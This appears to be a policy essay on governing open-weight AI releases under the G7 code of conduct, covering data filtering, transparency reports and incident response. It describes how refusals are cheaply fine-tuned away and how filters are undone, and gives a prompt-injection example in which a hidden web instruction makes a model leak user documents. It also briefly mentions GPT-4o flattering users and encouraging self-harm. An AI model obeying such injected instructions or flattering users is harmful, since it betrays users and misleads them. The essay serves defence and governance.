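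Test scores also don't measure cost. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both always solved, and calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices. A release can increase harm by making an existing ability about 45 times cheaper, even if the model scores no higher than its rivals. Wallace and colleagues note that their comparison left out, among other factors, how easy models are to run and fine-tune.

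Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose five developers in turn each publish a model that scores four points above the best open model so far on a test of dangerous biology. Each can call its marginal risk small, but together they have raised the score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore argue that developers should consider absolute risk as well. In practice, a developer should set a fixed limit for each serious danger and keep to it even if a rival's model has already exceeded it, because otherwise the least careful company to publish sets the standard for everyone who follows.

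### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Because people can remove a model's refusals, some developers try to keep it from learning dangerous material. This falls under the "mitigation" half of Action 1, and the developer has to do it before training begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they removed every document that matched a list of keywords related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. For others, they ran the flagged documents through a small classifier in the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for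 dangerous knowledge.

The filtered models did poorly on that test but matched the others on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing biology, the models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. However, an attack that combined further training with supplying the information alongside the question defeated all of the defences.

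OpenAI also filtered its data for gpt-oss, but with much less effect. The company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been halved, and found no clear difference in biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works depends on how a developer does it. It seems to work better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or for behaviour such as toxicity. Another likely reason for the gpt-oss result is that a model can learn a good deal from the half of the data that remains.

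Research published in 2026 supports the finding that filtering training data works better than later fixes, but also shows that it gives limited protection. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering was up to ten times as robust as a leading method of making a model "unlearn" what it knows, and that this advantage grew with model size, up to 1.8 billion weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) worked out what it takes to reverse filtering.

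Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the British institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities almost intact. It had more effect on larger models. But further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing for this cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model.

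Researchers estimated that an attacker could undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100, because each of the 10,000 training steps is cheap. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it, which will stop some people. Averages can also mislead. In the largest protein model, retroviruses were the only viral family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made the model worse at predicting the effects of mutations. A developer who reports one average for all viruses might claim protection that it does not have for most of them.

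The newest results are more hopeful. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also suppressed the unwanted knowledge during training. A model of one billion weights then needed over 20 times as much further training text to regain medical knowledge as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor held for a filter that costs $50 to reverse, the cost would rise to about $1,000. That might put off a casual user, but the attacker in OpenAI's study had more than a thousand times that amount to spend.

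Filtering is therefore worth doing, especially since it requires little of the developer, but it does not establish that a release is safe. A developer who filters should still test a copy of the model with the missing knowledge restored, and judge the release by that result.

### Personal data and copyrighted text

In Action 11, the G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful biases, and to protect privacy and intellectual property, including copyrighted work. Suitable measures "could include" transparency, training methods that preserve privacy, and testing and fine-tuning so that systems do not reveal confidential or sensitive data.

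Language models can memorise and repeat passages from their training data, particularly passages that occur many times. A model might give out a private person's address or reproduce pages of a novel. With open weights, the memorised text stays in every downloaded copy and its derivatives, even after the developer publishes a corrected version.

Fine-tuning, one of the measures the G7 suggests, is also a weaker safeguard when weights are open. A developer can train a model to decline requests for personal data, but someone else can train that refusal away. Methods meant to erase knowledge from a finished model do not solve the problem either. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and there is little reason to expect them to work better on personal data such as telephone numbers.

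Removing data before training should work better for personal information than for biology. An attacker can restore a model's knowledge of viruses by training it on sequences from public databases, but he could restore someone's private address only if he already had it, and then he would not need the model. For the same reason, a developer who removes a novel from the training data does not distribute it with the weights, even if someone who owns a copy could later train the model on it.

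Suppose the Tokyo company that fine-tunes a foreign model on medical Japanese has used hospital notes, and some of them still contain patients' names. After release, a patient finds that the model links her name to a diagnosis. The company can clean the data, train again and ask hospitals to switch, but it cannot recall the first version. It should therefore remove names before training. Before publication, it should also make a copy of the model that no longer refuses requests and check whether that copy completes passages from the notes, because testing only the version that refuses would repeat the mistake of judging gpt-oss by its score of zero.

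### What a small developer can afford

The G7 asks for effort in proportion to the risk, which allows for developers that cannot repeat OpenAI's study. A university group, for example, has no seven-figure computing budget and no staff of biologists. OpenAI recruited 12 experts with doctorates just to set the human baseline on one of its tests. Tse and colleagues accept simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier.

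The computing for such a test is cheaper than the objection implies. The seven-billion-weight university model from the earlier example needed about 8.4 × 10^22 operations to train. At the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is about 69,000 chip-hours, or roughly $280,000. Testing the same model with a fine-tuning run like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. The group could repeat the test ten times, with different kinds of data, for less than 0.2% of its training budget.

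Developers do not have to invent their own tests. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering and evaluation code along with their models, and their main biology test is public. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government body, issues evaluation guidance that is a natural starting point for Japanese developers. A developer adapting an existing model can save more work by building on the base developer's published results. The Tokyo company could run the same safety tests before and after its own fine-tuning, compare the results, and add tests for the new medical uses.

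Expertise is harder to obtain than computing. Language researchers usually cannot judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help a criminal. This matters most for small biological models, which, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, developers typically release with open weights. If a laboratory has good reason to suspect that its biological model poses a serious danger but has nobody able to test for it, it should withhold the weights until it finds outside help.

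### From test results to a release decision

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by risk. A model in the green zone poses acceptable risk even after others have modified it, so the developer can release it in full. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, gives the weights only to vetted researchers, or offers it as a hosted service while testing continues. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

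Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3, according to the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Citing the model's potential for misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model as a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. This is the company's own account, and the framework does not specify what result would have stopped the release. Still, the order was right, because Z.AI could cancel the release until it published the weights.

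Releasing a model in stages suits the G7's request for tests at several checkpoints, because each stage gives the developer evidence from real users before the next. It does not replace tests of modified copies, because customers of a hosted service do not have the weights and so cannot show what people will do with them.

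## Documenting the release and sharing safety information

After testing a model and deciding to publish its weights, a developer still has to decide who should see the test results. Under Action 3 it reports publicly on the model, under Action 4 it shares safety information with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society, and under Action 5 it discloses the policies behind its decisions.

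The transparency report in Action 3 should accompany every significant new release, and the developer should keep it up to date. The G7 gives four examples of what belongs in it:

- details of the evaluations for safety, security and societal risks, and for risks to human rights
- what the model can do, and any serious limits that affect where people should use it
- an assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy
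- the results of the red-teaming that informed the decision to move the model out of development

The items listed for the report are examples, so a developer can leave one out but should have a reason. The report should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the model's output and use it properly. Developers should also state publicly which uses are inappropriate.

### Writing for people who will alter the model

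The publisher of an open-weight model can document limits on its use but, unlike a company that runs a hosted service, cannot enforce them. People who fine-tune the model, build it into a product or host it for others read the documentation and decide whether to follow it.

| What a hosted service does itself | What an open-weight developer has to write down |
|---|---|
| Screens requests and answers with filters | Which filters to install, and how the model behaved in tests without them |
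| Chooses the model's standing instructions and technical settings | The recommended settings, and the format in which the model expects a conversation |
| Blocks uses for which the model is unfit | Which uses the developer tested, and which to avoid |
| Replaces a faulty version | Version numbers, known faults and where new versions will appear |
| Closes the accounts of abusers | Terms of use, in the licence or in a separate policy |

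OpenAI called the document it released with gpt-oss a "model card" instead of a "system card" because other people would build the systems. It warned that some of these systems would need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. It also explained how to format conversations. For example, a deployer should delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns before sending the next question. A deployer who overlooks this may get a worse model than the one OpenAI tested.

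Terms of use are awkward for an open release because a developer that lists forbidden uses in its licence may lose the EU's exemption for open-source models. OpenAI chose the open-source licence Apache 2.0, which has no such list, and published a usage policy alongside it. A developer can also put advice in the model card without affecting the licence, but users don't have to follow it.

### Checking the documents for Rakuten AI 3.0

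The Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026, also under Apache 2.0. Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC, a Japanese government programme that supports developers of generative AI, paid part of the training cost. Rakuten adapted an existing model with its own Japanese and English data, so it is in much the same position as the Tokyo company in the earlier examples. The release is large enough to count as significant on any reading of Action 3.

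The table compares the announcement and the late July 2026 version of the model card against the four items. The gpt-oss card serves as a comparison.

| Item in Action 3 | Rakuten AI 3.0 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation details | Absent: no safety, security or societal tests | Met: tests of forbidden content, jailbreaks (tricks that get past refusals), invented facts, bias, biology and hacking |
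| Capacities and limits | Partly met: four tests of ability in Japanese and technical specifications, but no limits particular to this model | Met: scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding, health and 14 languages, and a warning against medical diagnosis |
| Effects on safety and society | Absent: one general warning, with no assessment | Met, though briefly on fairness and bias |
| Red-teaming results | Absent | Met: results for copies that OpenAI trained to be dangerous, and the advice of outside reviewers |

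Rakuten's four tests cover Japanese culture and history, graduate-level reasoning, competition mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They help a company choose a Japanese model for office work, but they don't measure whether the model will refuse to help a patient attempt suicide or whether Rakuten's additional training weakened the original model's refusals, which a hospital would want to know.

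The model card has three sentences on limitations. In them, Rakuten (2026) says that the model writes on many topics, that like all large language models it may produce "biased, inaccurate, or unsafe outputs", and that users should be careful and put "appropriate safeguards" in place, but it does not suggest any particular safeguard. Rakuten used almost the same warning for RakutenAI-7B, an earlier and far smaller model whose card NVIDIA also carries. A generous marker could call the third item partly met, but the warning would fit any language model and does not assess this one specifically.

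Rakuten may well have run safety tests that it did not publish. Action 3, however, is about what a developer makes public.

The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair, since few developers can afford its testing programme. OpenAI's card is also uneven, with about ten pages on dangerous capabilities, less than one on fairness and bias, and no section on human rights. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the card for an open-weight model from April 2026, is a more modest standard. Google DeepMind lists the kinds of harmful content it tested for, says it ran all the tests without filters, and reports "minimal policy violations" and a large improvement on the previous generation. The card gives no safety figures, so a reader cannot tell how many violations Google DeepMind considers minimal, and its safety section has no results for fine-tuned copies. It therefore rates "partly met" on evaluation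 details.

With little effort, Rakuten could have run one public safety test in Japanese and English on both the original model and its own, and published the scores side by side. The Hugging Face account rakuten-junliu made this kind of comparison for ability in *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, after compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. The compressed copy scored 95.00 on school mathematics, against 94.39 for the uncompressed model, and 84.69 on general knowledge, against 85.27. A hospital would learn more from the same comparison for refusals than from the present warning.

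### The base model that Rakuten did not name

Good documentation for a derivative model starts with the name of the base model. Rakuten credited only "the best from the open source community", which could mean software tools. The Japanese wording was clearer. According to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026), Rakuten had built on a model from that community, but the article does not name the model either.

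Developers identified the model underlying Rakuten's release within hours. According to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), they opened the configuration file that came with the weights and found an entry for DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, citing the Chinese outlet Guancha, adds that Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's licence file and added its copyright notice only after users complained. Both articles have a mocking tone, but their technical claim is easy to believe because Rakuten's own model card gives 671 billion weights, with 37 billion active for each token, the same figures as DeepSeek V3. World Journal also acknowledges that fine-tuning an open model is normal practice and that Rakuten had probably broken no law.

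Rakuten had been more open before. For RakutenAI-7B it named the base, Mistral-7B, and described how it had enlarged the vocabulary for Japanese.

The omission makes it harder for people who build on Rakuten's model to look up known flaws in the original and check the licence. World Journal describes DeepSeek V3 as available under the permissive MIT licence, but DeepSeek's repository has contained a separate licence for the weights, *LICENSE-MODEL* (2024), since the first release in December 2024. A commenter in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out the same split between code and weights. Terms can change between versions, so a company needs to know exactly which version Rakuten started from.

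The Hugging Face user TylorShine made *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR* by subtracting the weights of a DeepSeek V3 version labelled 0324 from those of Rakuten's model, treating that version as the base of Rakuten's model, and adding the difference to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. This was meant to isolate what Rakuten had taught its model and transfer it to another. Neither Rakuten's model card nor DeepSeek's could have warned users how the combination would behave, and only its maker can test it before others download it.

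### Whether publishing the weights is itself transparency

Some supporters of open release argue that publishing the weights makes a developer more transparent than any closed company, whatever the developer's model card looks like. Rakuten's case partly supports them. If Rakuten had offered the model only as a hosted service, nobody outside the company could have opened the configuration file. In a similar case in September 2026, the Saudi company HUMAIN presented a model as "100% Saudi". According to Huxiu, commenters noticed that its total and active weights, 428 billion and 23 billion, exactly matched those of a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and the man who had announced HUMAIN's model then confirmed its origin.

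With open weights, outsiders can also run tests that a closed developer would have to permit. They can remove the model's refusals, examine its internal workings and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. The operator of a hosted model may have changed or retired it by then. The British and American government institutes that measured the hacking abilities of recent Chinese open models could have run the weights on their own machines without the developers' permission.

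The counterargument begins with the training data, which nobody can determine from the weights. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat a memorised passage, which proves that the passage was in the data, but they can't prove that something was absent. If the Tokyo company claims to have removed every patient's name, an outsider might disprove the claim with one example but could never confirm it. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives it 0 for explaining how it acquired its data, despite its general statements about web pages, e-books and licensed data. The report comes from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores AI companies on disclosure.

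The EU's exemption for open-source models does not cover the public summary of training data, because releasing a model does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an early assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave Google's summary for the open-weight model 59.54% for transparency, a grade of C. The section on public datasets scored 6.92% because Google described whole sectors, such as education and government, when it should have listed the large datasets. The lab also found that the summary differed only minimally from the one for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro models.

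Weights don't contain the developer's test results either. Outsiders can run their own tests if they have the equipment. The compressed copy of Rakuten's model is still about 368 gigabytes, and its maker tested it on eight data-centre chips. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a student can examine it at home.

A more serious objection is that outsiders can inspect an open model only after its weights become public, when the developer can no longer withdraw them. A red-teaming report shows what the developer knew when it decided to release the model. If outsiders later find that the model gives real help with a weapon, only the developer's records can show whether the developer missed the danger or accepted it.

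Published weights do not replace any of the four items in Action 3, but they make the developer's report more valuable because others can check much of it. When OpenAI reports how often gpt-oss refuses a type of request, anyone can download the model and measure the rate themselves.

### Disclosing the policies behind a release

Under Action 5, developers should write, apply and disclose their policies on governance and risk, update them regularly and train staff in them. For an open-weight developer, the most useful policy to disclose is the rule for deciding whether to release a model: who decides, which modified copies they must see test results for, and which results would stop the release. OpenAI's gpt-oss card includes some of this, such as the "High" thresholds for dangerous capability and the conclusion of the internal group that reviewed the tests. A developer should publish its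 rule before the model is finished, since it will be tempted to adjust a rule that it writes afterwards.

Rakuten has disclosed some of its process, but not in the release documents. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, says that the company classifies risks according to Japanese and international standards. In October 2025, two months before Rakuten unveiled the new model, two of its managers, Saito and Hirate (2025), gave more detail to a panel of Japan's communications ministry in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*. They described reviews based on a risk framework during development, strict limits on sensitive data in training, and filters and monitoring against malicious prompts.

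Most of this protects Rakuten's own services. The filters and monitoring do not come with the download, so a company that installs Rakuten AI 3.0 has to build its own. Saito and Hirate were also not greatly concerned about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a model to answer illicit questions, because of how Rakuten developed its models at the time. That assurance can cover only the data Rakuten handled, not the data another company used to train the base model. A policy for derivatives ought to address that data too.

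The G7 also wants developers to disclose, "where appropriate", privacy policies that cover personal data, user prompts and outputs. This is easier for the developer of an open-weight model. When a hospital runs its own copy, the prompts never reach the developer, who can say so in one sentence. The hospital then needs the privacy policy, and the developer should explain this in the model card.

### Choosing who hears about a dangerous finding

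Under Action 4, developers should share evaluation reports and information on safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The G7 mentions industry, governments, civil society, academia and the public as recipients but leaves developers to decide who gets what. Some test results should not be public, at least not in full.

| Finding | The public | A government safety institute | Other developers |
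|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and conclusions from safety tests | At release | Full report before release | At release |
| A method that brings out a dangerous ability | The fact that the ability exists, and what the developer decided | Full details before the release decision | Only those whose models probably share the problem, in confidence |
| A new way round safeguards | Once deployers have had time to react | Promptly, if the harm could be serious | Promptly |
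| Attempts by criminals or hostile states to misuse a model | A summary, later | Promptly | Promptly, without users' personal data |

The public needs the conclusions of safety testing to judge a release, but not the details needed to reproduce a dangerous model. A developer can safely publish that a modified copy outperformed experts on a virology test, but it should not publish the training examples that produced that result. OpenAI took roughly this approach with gpt-oss. It published scores and an outline of its method, and withheld the dangerous copies.

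A developer could also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Sharing the full report with an outside institute reduces this problem, since the institute can at least contradict a misleading summary. For a Japanese developer, the obvious institute is Japan AISI. But an institute that publishes guidance may not be set up to receive confidential reports, so a developer should agree on a contact and a secure channel with it well before having anything urgent to send.

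The institute can influence the release only if the developer informs it before publishing the weights. Even if the developer goes ahead, early notice gives defenders more time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws that the model can find.

Safety information is hardest to share with competitors. A company may not want a rival to learn about its model's weaknesses, and Action 4 allows it to protect its intellectual property. Protecting intellectual property justifies withholding training methods, but it hardly justifies withholding the fact that a certain trick gets several companies' models to answer requests they would normally refuse. Small developers may not belong to any industry group that exchanges such information. The Tokyo company can still send what it finds to the developer of its base model, which can warn the makers of other derivatives if it knows who they are.

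The original developer often won't know which models were built on its own. Hugging Face displays a family tree for each model, which shows derivatives whose makers have declared the base. If a maker leaves the base out, as Rakuten did in its model card, the derivative may not appear in the tree, and the original developer then has no simple way to find it and pass on a warning.

### Disclosing a flaw when nobody can patch the copies

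Software companies have an established process for handling flaws. Whoever finds one tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and both publish the details once users can install it. This process fails at the fix for open-weight models, because old copies keep the flaw after the developer has published its details.

The harm from publishing a flaw depends on who could use it, and against whom. Suppose a researcher discovers a phrase that makes the model drop its refusals. Publishing the phrase helps someone who runs a private copy only slightly, since he can already train the refusals away or download a version without them. It helps deployers a good deal more, because they can add the phrase to their filters. The developer should warn the deployers it knows and publish soon afterwards.

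The choice is harder if the flaw lets an outsider attack somebody else's copy. Say a hospital uses the Tokyo company's model to summarise referral letters, and a sentence hidden in a letter can make the model reveal another patient's notes. Publishing the flaw at once would show attackers how to target every hospital that has not yet reacted, but if the company stays silent, hospitals will keep feeding letters to the model. The company should prepare a corrected version and a filter that catches the hidden sentence, send both to the hospitals it knows, and announce the flaw on a fixed date. That date should be early, perhaps two or three weeks away, because hospitals the company doesn't know about will learn of the danger only from the announcement.

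The worst case is a method for getting real help with a pathogen from the published weights. Releasing a new version does not solve the problem, because anyone who wants that help will keep the old one. Hosting services and deployers can block such requests on their own machines, so they need to know what to look for, and a safety institute needs the full details. The developer may never be able to publish the method. Withdrawing the file from its page will draw attention to that version, but it is still worth doing because it slows down people who do not already have a copy.

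Sharing safety information requires a private way to reach the developer, and a way for the developer to reach the people who run its model. Rakuten's card directs questions and feedback to the model's public discussion page or the company's AI website. Reporting the hidden-sentence attack on the discussion page would make it public. Rakuten's warnings also may not reach some users, because someone else has uploaded a copy of the model with the card from Rakuten (2026) pasted in, and corrections to the original card will not appear there. Before release, a developer should add to the card a confidential address for security reports and a mailing list that deployers can join without explaining what they use the model for.

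## Monitoring and responding after release

Action 2 applies once other people are running the model. In it, the G7 asks developers to address vulnerabilities and, "where appropriate", incidents and misuse. That qualifier may excuse a developer from tracing misuse on private machines, but not from dealing with a flaw that someone reports, because it doesn't apply to vulnerabilities.

A second qualifier applies to monitoring, which developers should do "as and when appropriate commensurate to the level of risk". The university group can therefore reasonably do little more than read and answer the messages it receives. The publisher of a near-frontier model should do far more, even though it can see just as little of what its users do.

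In the rest of Action 2, the G7 encourages developers to consider offering "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to people who find weaknesses, keeping records of reported incidents, and opening their reporting channels to many kinds of people. It sets no deadline for any of this. Open-weight developers can do all of this without observing users, so they should start with these measures.

### What a developer can still see

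Download counts are the easiest signal to get, but they are easy to misread. Google's June 2026 launch post, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, reports more than 150 million downloads of the Gemma 4 models about two months after they first appeared. That figure is a useful measure of how far a flaw could spread, but not of how many people use the models. One company's servers may download the same file every time they restart, while a single downloaded file may serve a whole hospital. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), whose researchers had access to Hugging Face's internal data, treats the public counts as less precise than de-duplicated ones.

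Copies also spread by other routes. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) scanned the internet for unsecured computers running Ollama, a program for using models on one's own machine. The number of different model names on these computers rose from 1,797 on the first day of the study to 5,643 on the last. Such a scan finds use that a developer's download page doesn't record, but only on unsecured machines, so it would miss a careful criminal.

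Public records of derivatives show some of what people do with a model after downloading it. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) puts the whole Gemma family at more than a billion downloads and over 100,000 published variants by August 2026. With roughly one published variant for every 10,000 downloads, nearly everything people do with Gemma leaves no public record. Even the published variants are hard to count. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identifies derivatives through the tag in which a maker names the base model. It excludes models with five or fewer downloads, along with copies that people converted to run on home computers. Those exclusions make sense for measuring influence, but a developer tracing a flaw would want to include the converted copies because they contain the flaw too.

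Some people who make dangerous derivatives publish them openly. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 Hugging Face repositories that held models with altered safety behaviour. A developer can search for such versions of its own model every week to learn how quickly people remove its safeguards and by what method, but it won't learn who downloads the altered versions or why.

Users who want a model to work report problems in its repository discussions, the public message boards attached to the model's page. The Japanese company ABEJA, for example, takes vulnerability reports through the repository where it publishes its model. Discussions help developers find bugs but are a poor way to find misuse, since someone using the model for fraud has no reason to post there.

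Bug bounties have the same blind spot, but they can uncover a flaw before anyone exploits it. They suit open weights well because testers can work on their own copies for months without using the developer's servers. But testers need to know that the developer won't sue them. According to Casper and colleagues, many open-weight developers take part in bounty schemes, but some major ones do not consistently promise legal protection and even put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith testing. Promising protection costs a small developer much less than prize money.

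Companies that host the model for paying customers have the best information about misuse, because they can see requests and accounts. A host may notice, for example, that forty new accounts are asking for the same kind of phishing letter. But it may be reluctant to discuss its customers with the developer, which is often a competitor. The developer can ask for regular summaries without personal data, and should ask before release, while the host still wants early access to the model.

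Developers get information later from incident databases, which collect public accounts of harm involving AI, and from published research. A database entry about a cloned voice in a fraud case helps a developer only if somebody has identified the model that made the voice. Research is more exact, but researchers choose popular models and interesting flaws, so they may never study a medical derivative used in thirty Japanese hospitals.

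Tse and colleagues suggest supplementing these signals with indirect ones. A developer that also runs a closed model can study how people abuse it and assume that others are trying the same things with the open one. It can also test publicly hosted derivatives and join shared warning systems. Tse and colleagues accept that these measures do not close the gap, and they call monitoring of open-weight models "methodologically underdeveloped". The signals can alert a developer to a widespread problem, but they cannot show that no problem exists.

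### Five responses and what they do to existing copies

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show how much a developer's ability to respond depends on the form of release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for its users. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

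An open-weight developer that learns of a problem has five responses.

| Response | Effect on new downloads | Effect on copies already taken |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected version | People who use the official page get the fix | None until the holder replaces the file |
| Public warning | People can choose another model or add a filter | The weights stay the same, but a deployer who reads the warning can change how it uses them |
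| Withdrawal of the official copy | The model becomes harder to find | None |
| Request to a platform | The platform can remove re-uploaded copies and dangerous derivatives | None on private machines, though a platform that runs the model for customers can stop doing so |
| Licence enforcement | A company that fears a lawsuit may stay away | A known company may have to stop, while an anonymous user can carry on |

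People who have fine-tuned the old version cannot simply install a corrected one, because replacing the weights would erase their changes. They have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected base and test the result. If the correction is small, the developer can help by also publishing the difference between the old and new weights as a separate file, which people can try adding to their fine-tuned models. This may not work on a heavily altered model, so they have to test that result too.

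Platforms can act against many copies of a model at once, but they have to find them first. Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to identify and remove models that break platform rules. It is therefore more effective for a developer to send the platform a list of addresses than to ask it to search for the copies.

Licence enforcement depends on what the licence forbids. Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, a user who makes malware with the model may be committing a crime but is probably not breaching the licence. Tse and colleagues cite research in which derivatives uploaded to platforms did not reliably keep the use restrictions of the originals, so someone who downloads a derivative may never see those restrictions.

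### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft's 2025 release of a text-to-speech model shows how several of these responses work in practice. According to *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, the company published the model on 25 August. It could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. On 5 September, Microsoft announced that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the text-to-speech code. It did not describe the misuse or explain how it had found out, but it evidently learned of it within eleven days of the release.

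In an earlier version of the notice, preserved in someone else's copy of the page, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could never have met that condition for files that other people already had. The later version, which mentions only the removal of the code, is more realistic.

Microsoft had lost control of the larger version of the model before the notice appeared. According to a Hugging Face collection called *vibevoice-models*, a user re-uploaded it on 4 September, and Microsoft then removed its own copy. Other users restored the missing code in a community repository. The MIT licence allowed both the re-upload and the restored code, so Microsoft could not have used copyright to stop them. Microsoft's page still links to the smaller version, which has 1.5 billion weights, although the demonstration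 is disabled.

In August 2026, almost a year after the withdrawal, Hugging Face still hosted a copy of *VibeVoice* made from the first re-upload. The uploader had also copied Microsoft's model card, including an email address for reports and a promise to update "this repository" if problems were found. Microsoft cannot keep that promise because it does not control the copy's repository. The page showed three downloads in the previous month. Withdrawal may have reduced casual use, but this count covers only one of several copies and is not enough to show whether it did.

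Microsoft's response is a fair example of Action 2. The company noticed misuse, acted quickly and told the public. It could also have described the kind of misuse, which would have helped banks and telephone companies watch for it, though even a better notice would not have recovered the files.

### A flaw reported on day 30

The code has no timetable for responding to a report, so the following one is illustrative. Suppose a company has published a near-frontier model with several hundred billion weights. Thirty days later, a researcher reports that when the model has a browser and access to files, an instruction hidden in a web page can make it send a user's documents to a stranger.

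| Day after release | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 30 | Confirms receipt and opens an incident record |
| 31 to 33 | Reproduces the attack on the official weights, on compressed copies and on several popular derivatives |
| 34 | Blocks the attack in its own hosted service, informs a government safety institute, and gives a filter to companies that run the model for customers |
| 37 | Privately sends the filter and a test for the flaw to the makers of the 20 most used derivatives |
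| 44 | Publishes corrected weights, a warning and the filter, and posts a notice on the page of every derivative whose maker has named the base model |
| 58 | Tests the popular derivatives again, writes to makers who have not reacted, and asks platforms to put a warning on those pages |
| 120 | Publishes a summary of the incident record, including what it does not know |

The private notice on day 37 goes to so few people because telling the maker of every derivative would amount to telling the public. The Gemma family, for example, has over 100,000 published variants. The company should rank derivatives by use and by the harm they could do, and contact a hospital supplier with few downloads before the maker of a popular model for writing fan fiction. Everyone else learns on day 44, at the same time as potential attackers.

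If training and testing a correction takes longer than fourteen days, the company should still publish the warning and the filter on day 44 and release the new weights later. If it finds that criminals are already using the attack, it should publish immediately, because delay would no longer protect the people who need protection.

A busy company will be tempted to skip the step on day 58, when it runs the same test on the 20 derivatives again. Without that step, the company knows only that it sent a message. The second test would show, for example, that twelve makers had fixed the flaw and eight had not, which is about as close as an open-weight developer can get to measuring its own response. The company can also use the record to prepare its next release, by checking whether its tests before publication should have caught a flaw of this kind.

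### Watermarks and model identifiers

A developer investigating misuse needs to know whether its model produced a suspicious text or recording. Action 7 covers tools for determining this, "where technically feasible". The identifying data should name the service or model that made the content but need not include anything about the user.

A common watermark for text influences the model's choice of words. At each step, the software uses a secret key to mark half of the possible next tokens as favoured, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose one of them. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. An ordinary passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100, give or take seven. If the count is 135, the probability of getting a number that high by chance is less than one in a million.

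When the program running an open model adds the watermark, anyone who runs their own copy can skip that step. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish such methods from watermarks that developers train into the weights, so that the model produces the pattern whatever program runs it.

Watermarks built into a model's weights are sturdier, but not by much so far. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which watermarks for attributing content could become undetectable after people compressed a model, fine-tuned it, merged it with another or removed some of its weights. Many users make these changes for good reasons. A hospital that compresses a model to fit its computers could destroy the watermark without knowing it was there. Researchers also lack a standard test for realistic combinations of changes, such as fine-tuning followed by compression.

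Microsoft's measures for VibeVoice show how controls in a hosted service differ from controls in a weights file. The copied model card lists an audible sentence announcing that AI made the recording, an inaudible watermark, and logs of requests for detecting abuse. The maker of the *vibevoice-models* collection describes all three as "baked into the released weights", but the logs cannot be, because a weights file cannot record requests or send them to anyone. Anybody with a sound editor can cut out the spoken sentence. The inaudible watermark is the most useful of the three for an investigator, provided the person who made the recording left it intact.

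Developers can also make the model itself identifiable. They can train it to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern to its weights that a test can detect. Even without such a mark, researchers can sometimes compare two sets of weights and infer that one came from the other. The November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes these methods as a way to trace open-weight models, which circulate on dark-web forums as well as on the main platforms.

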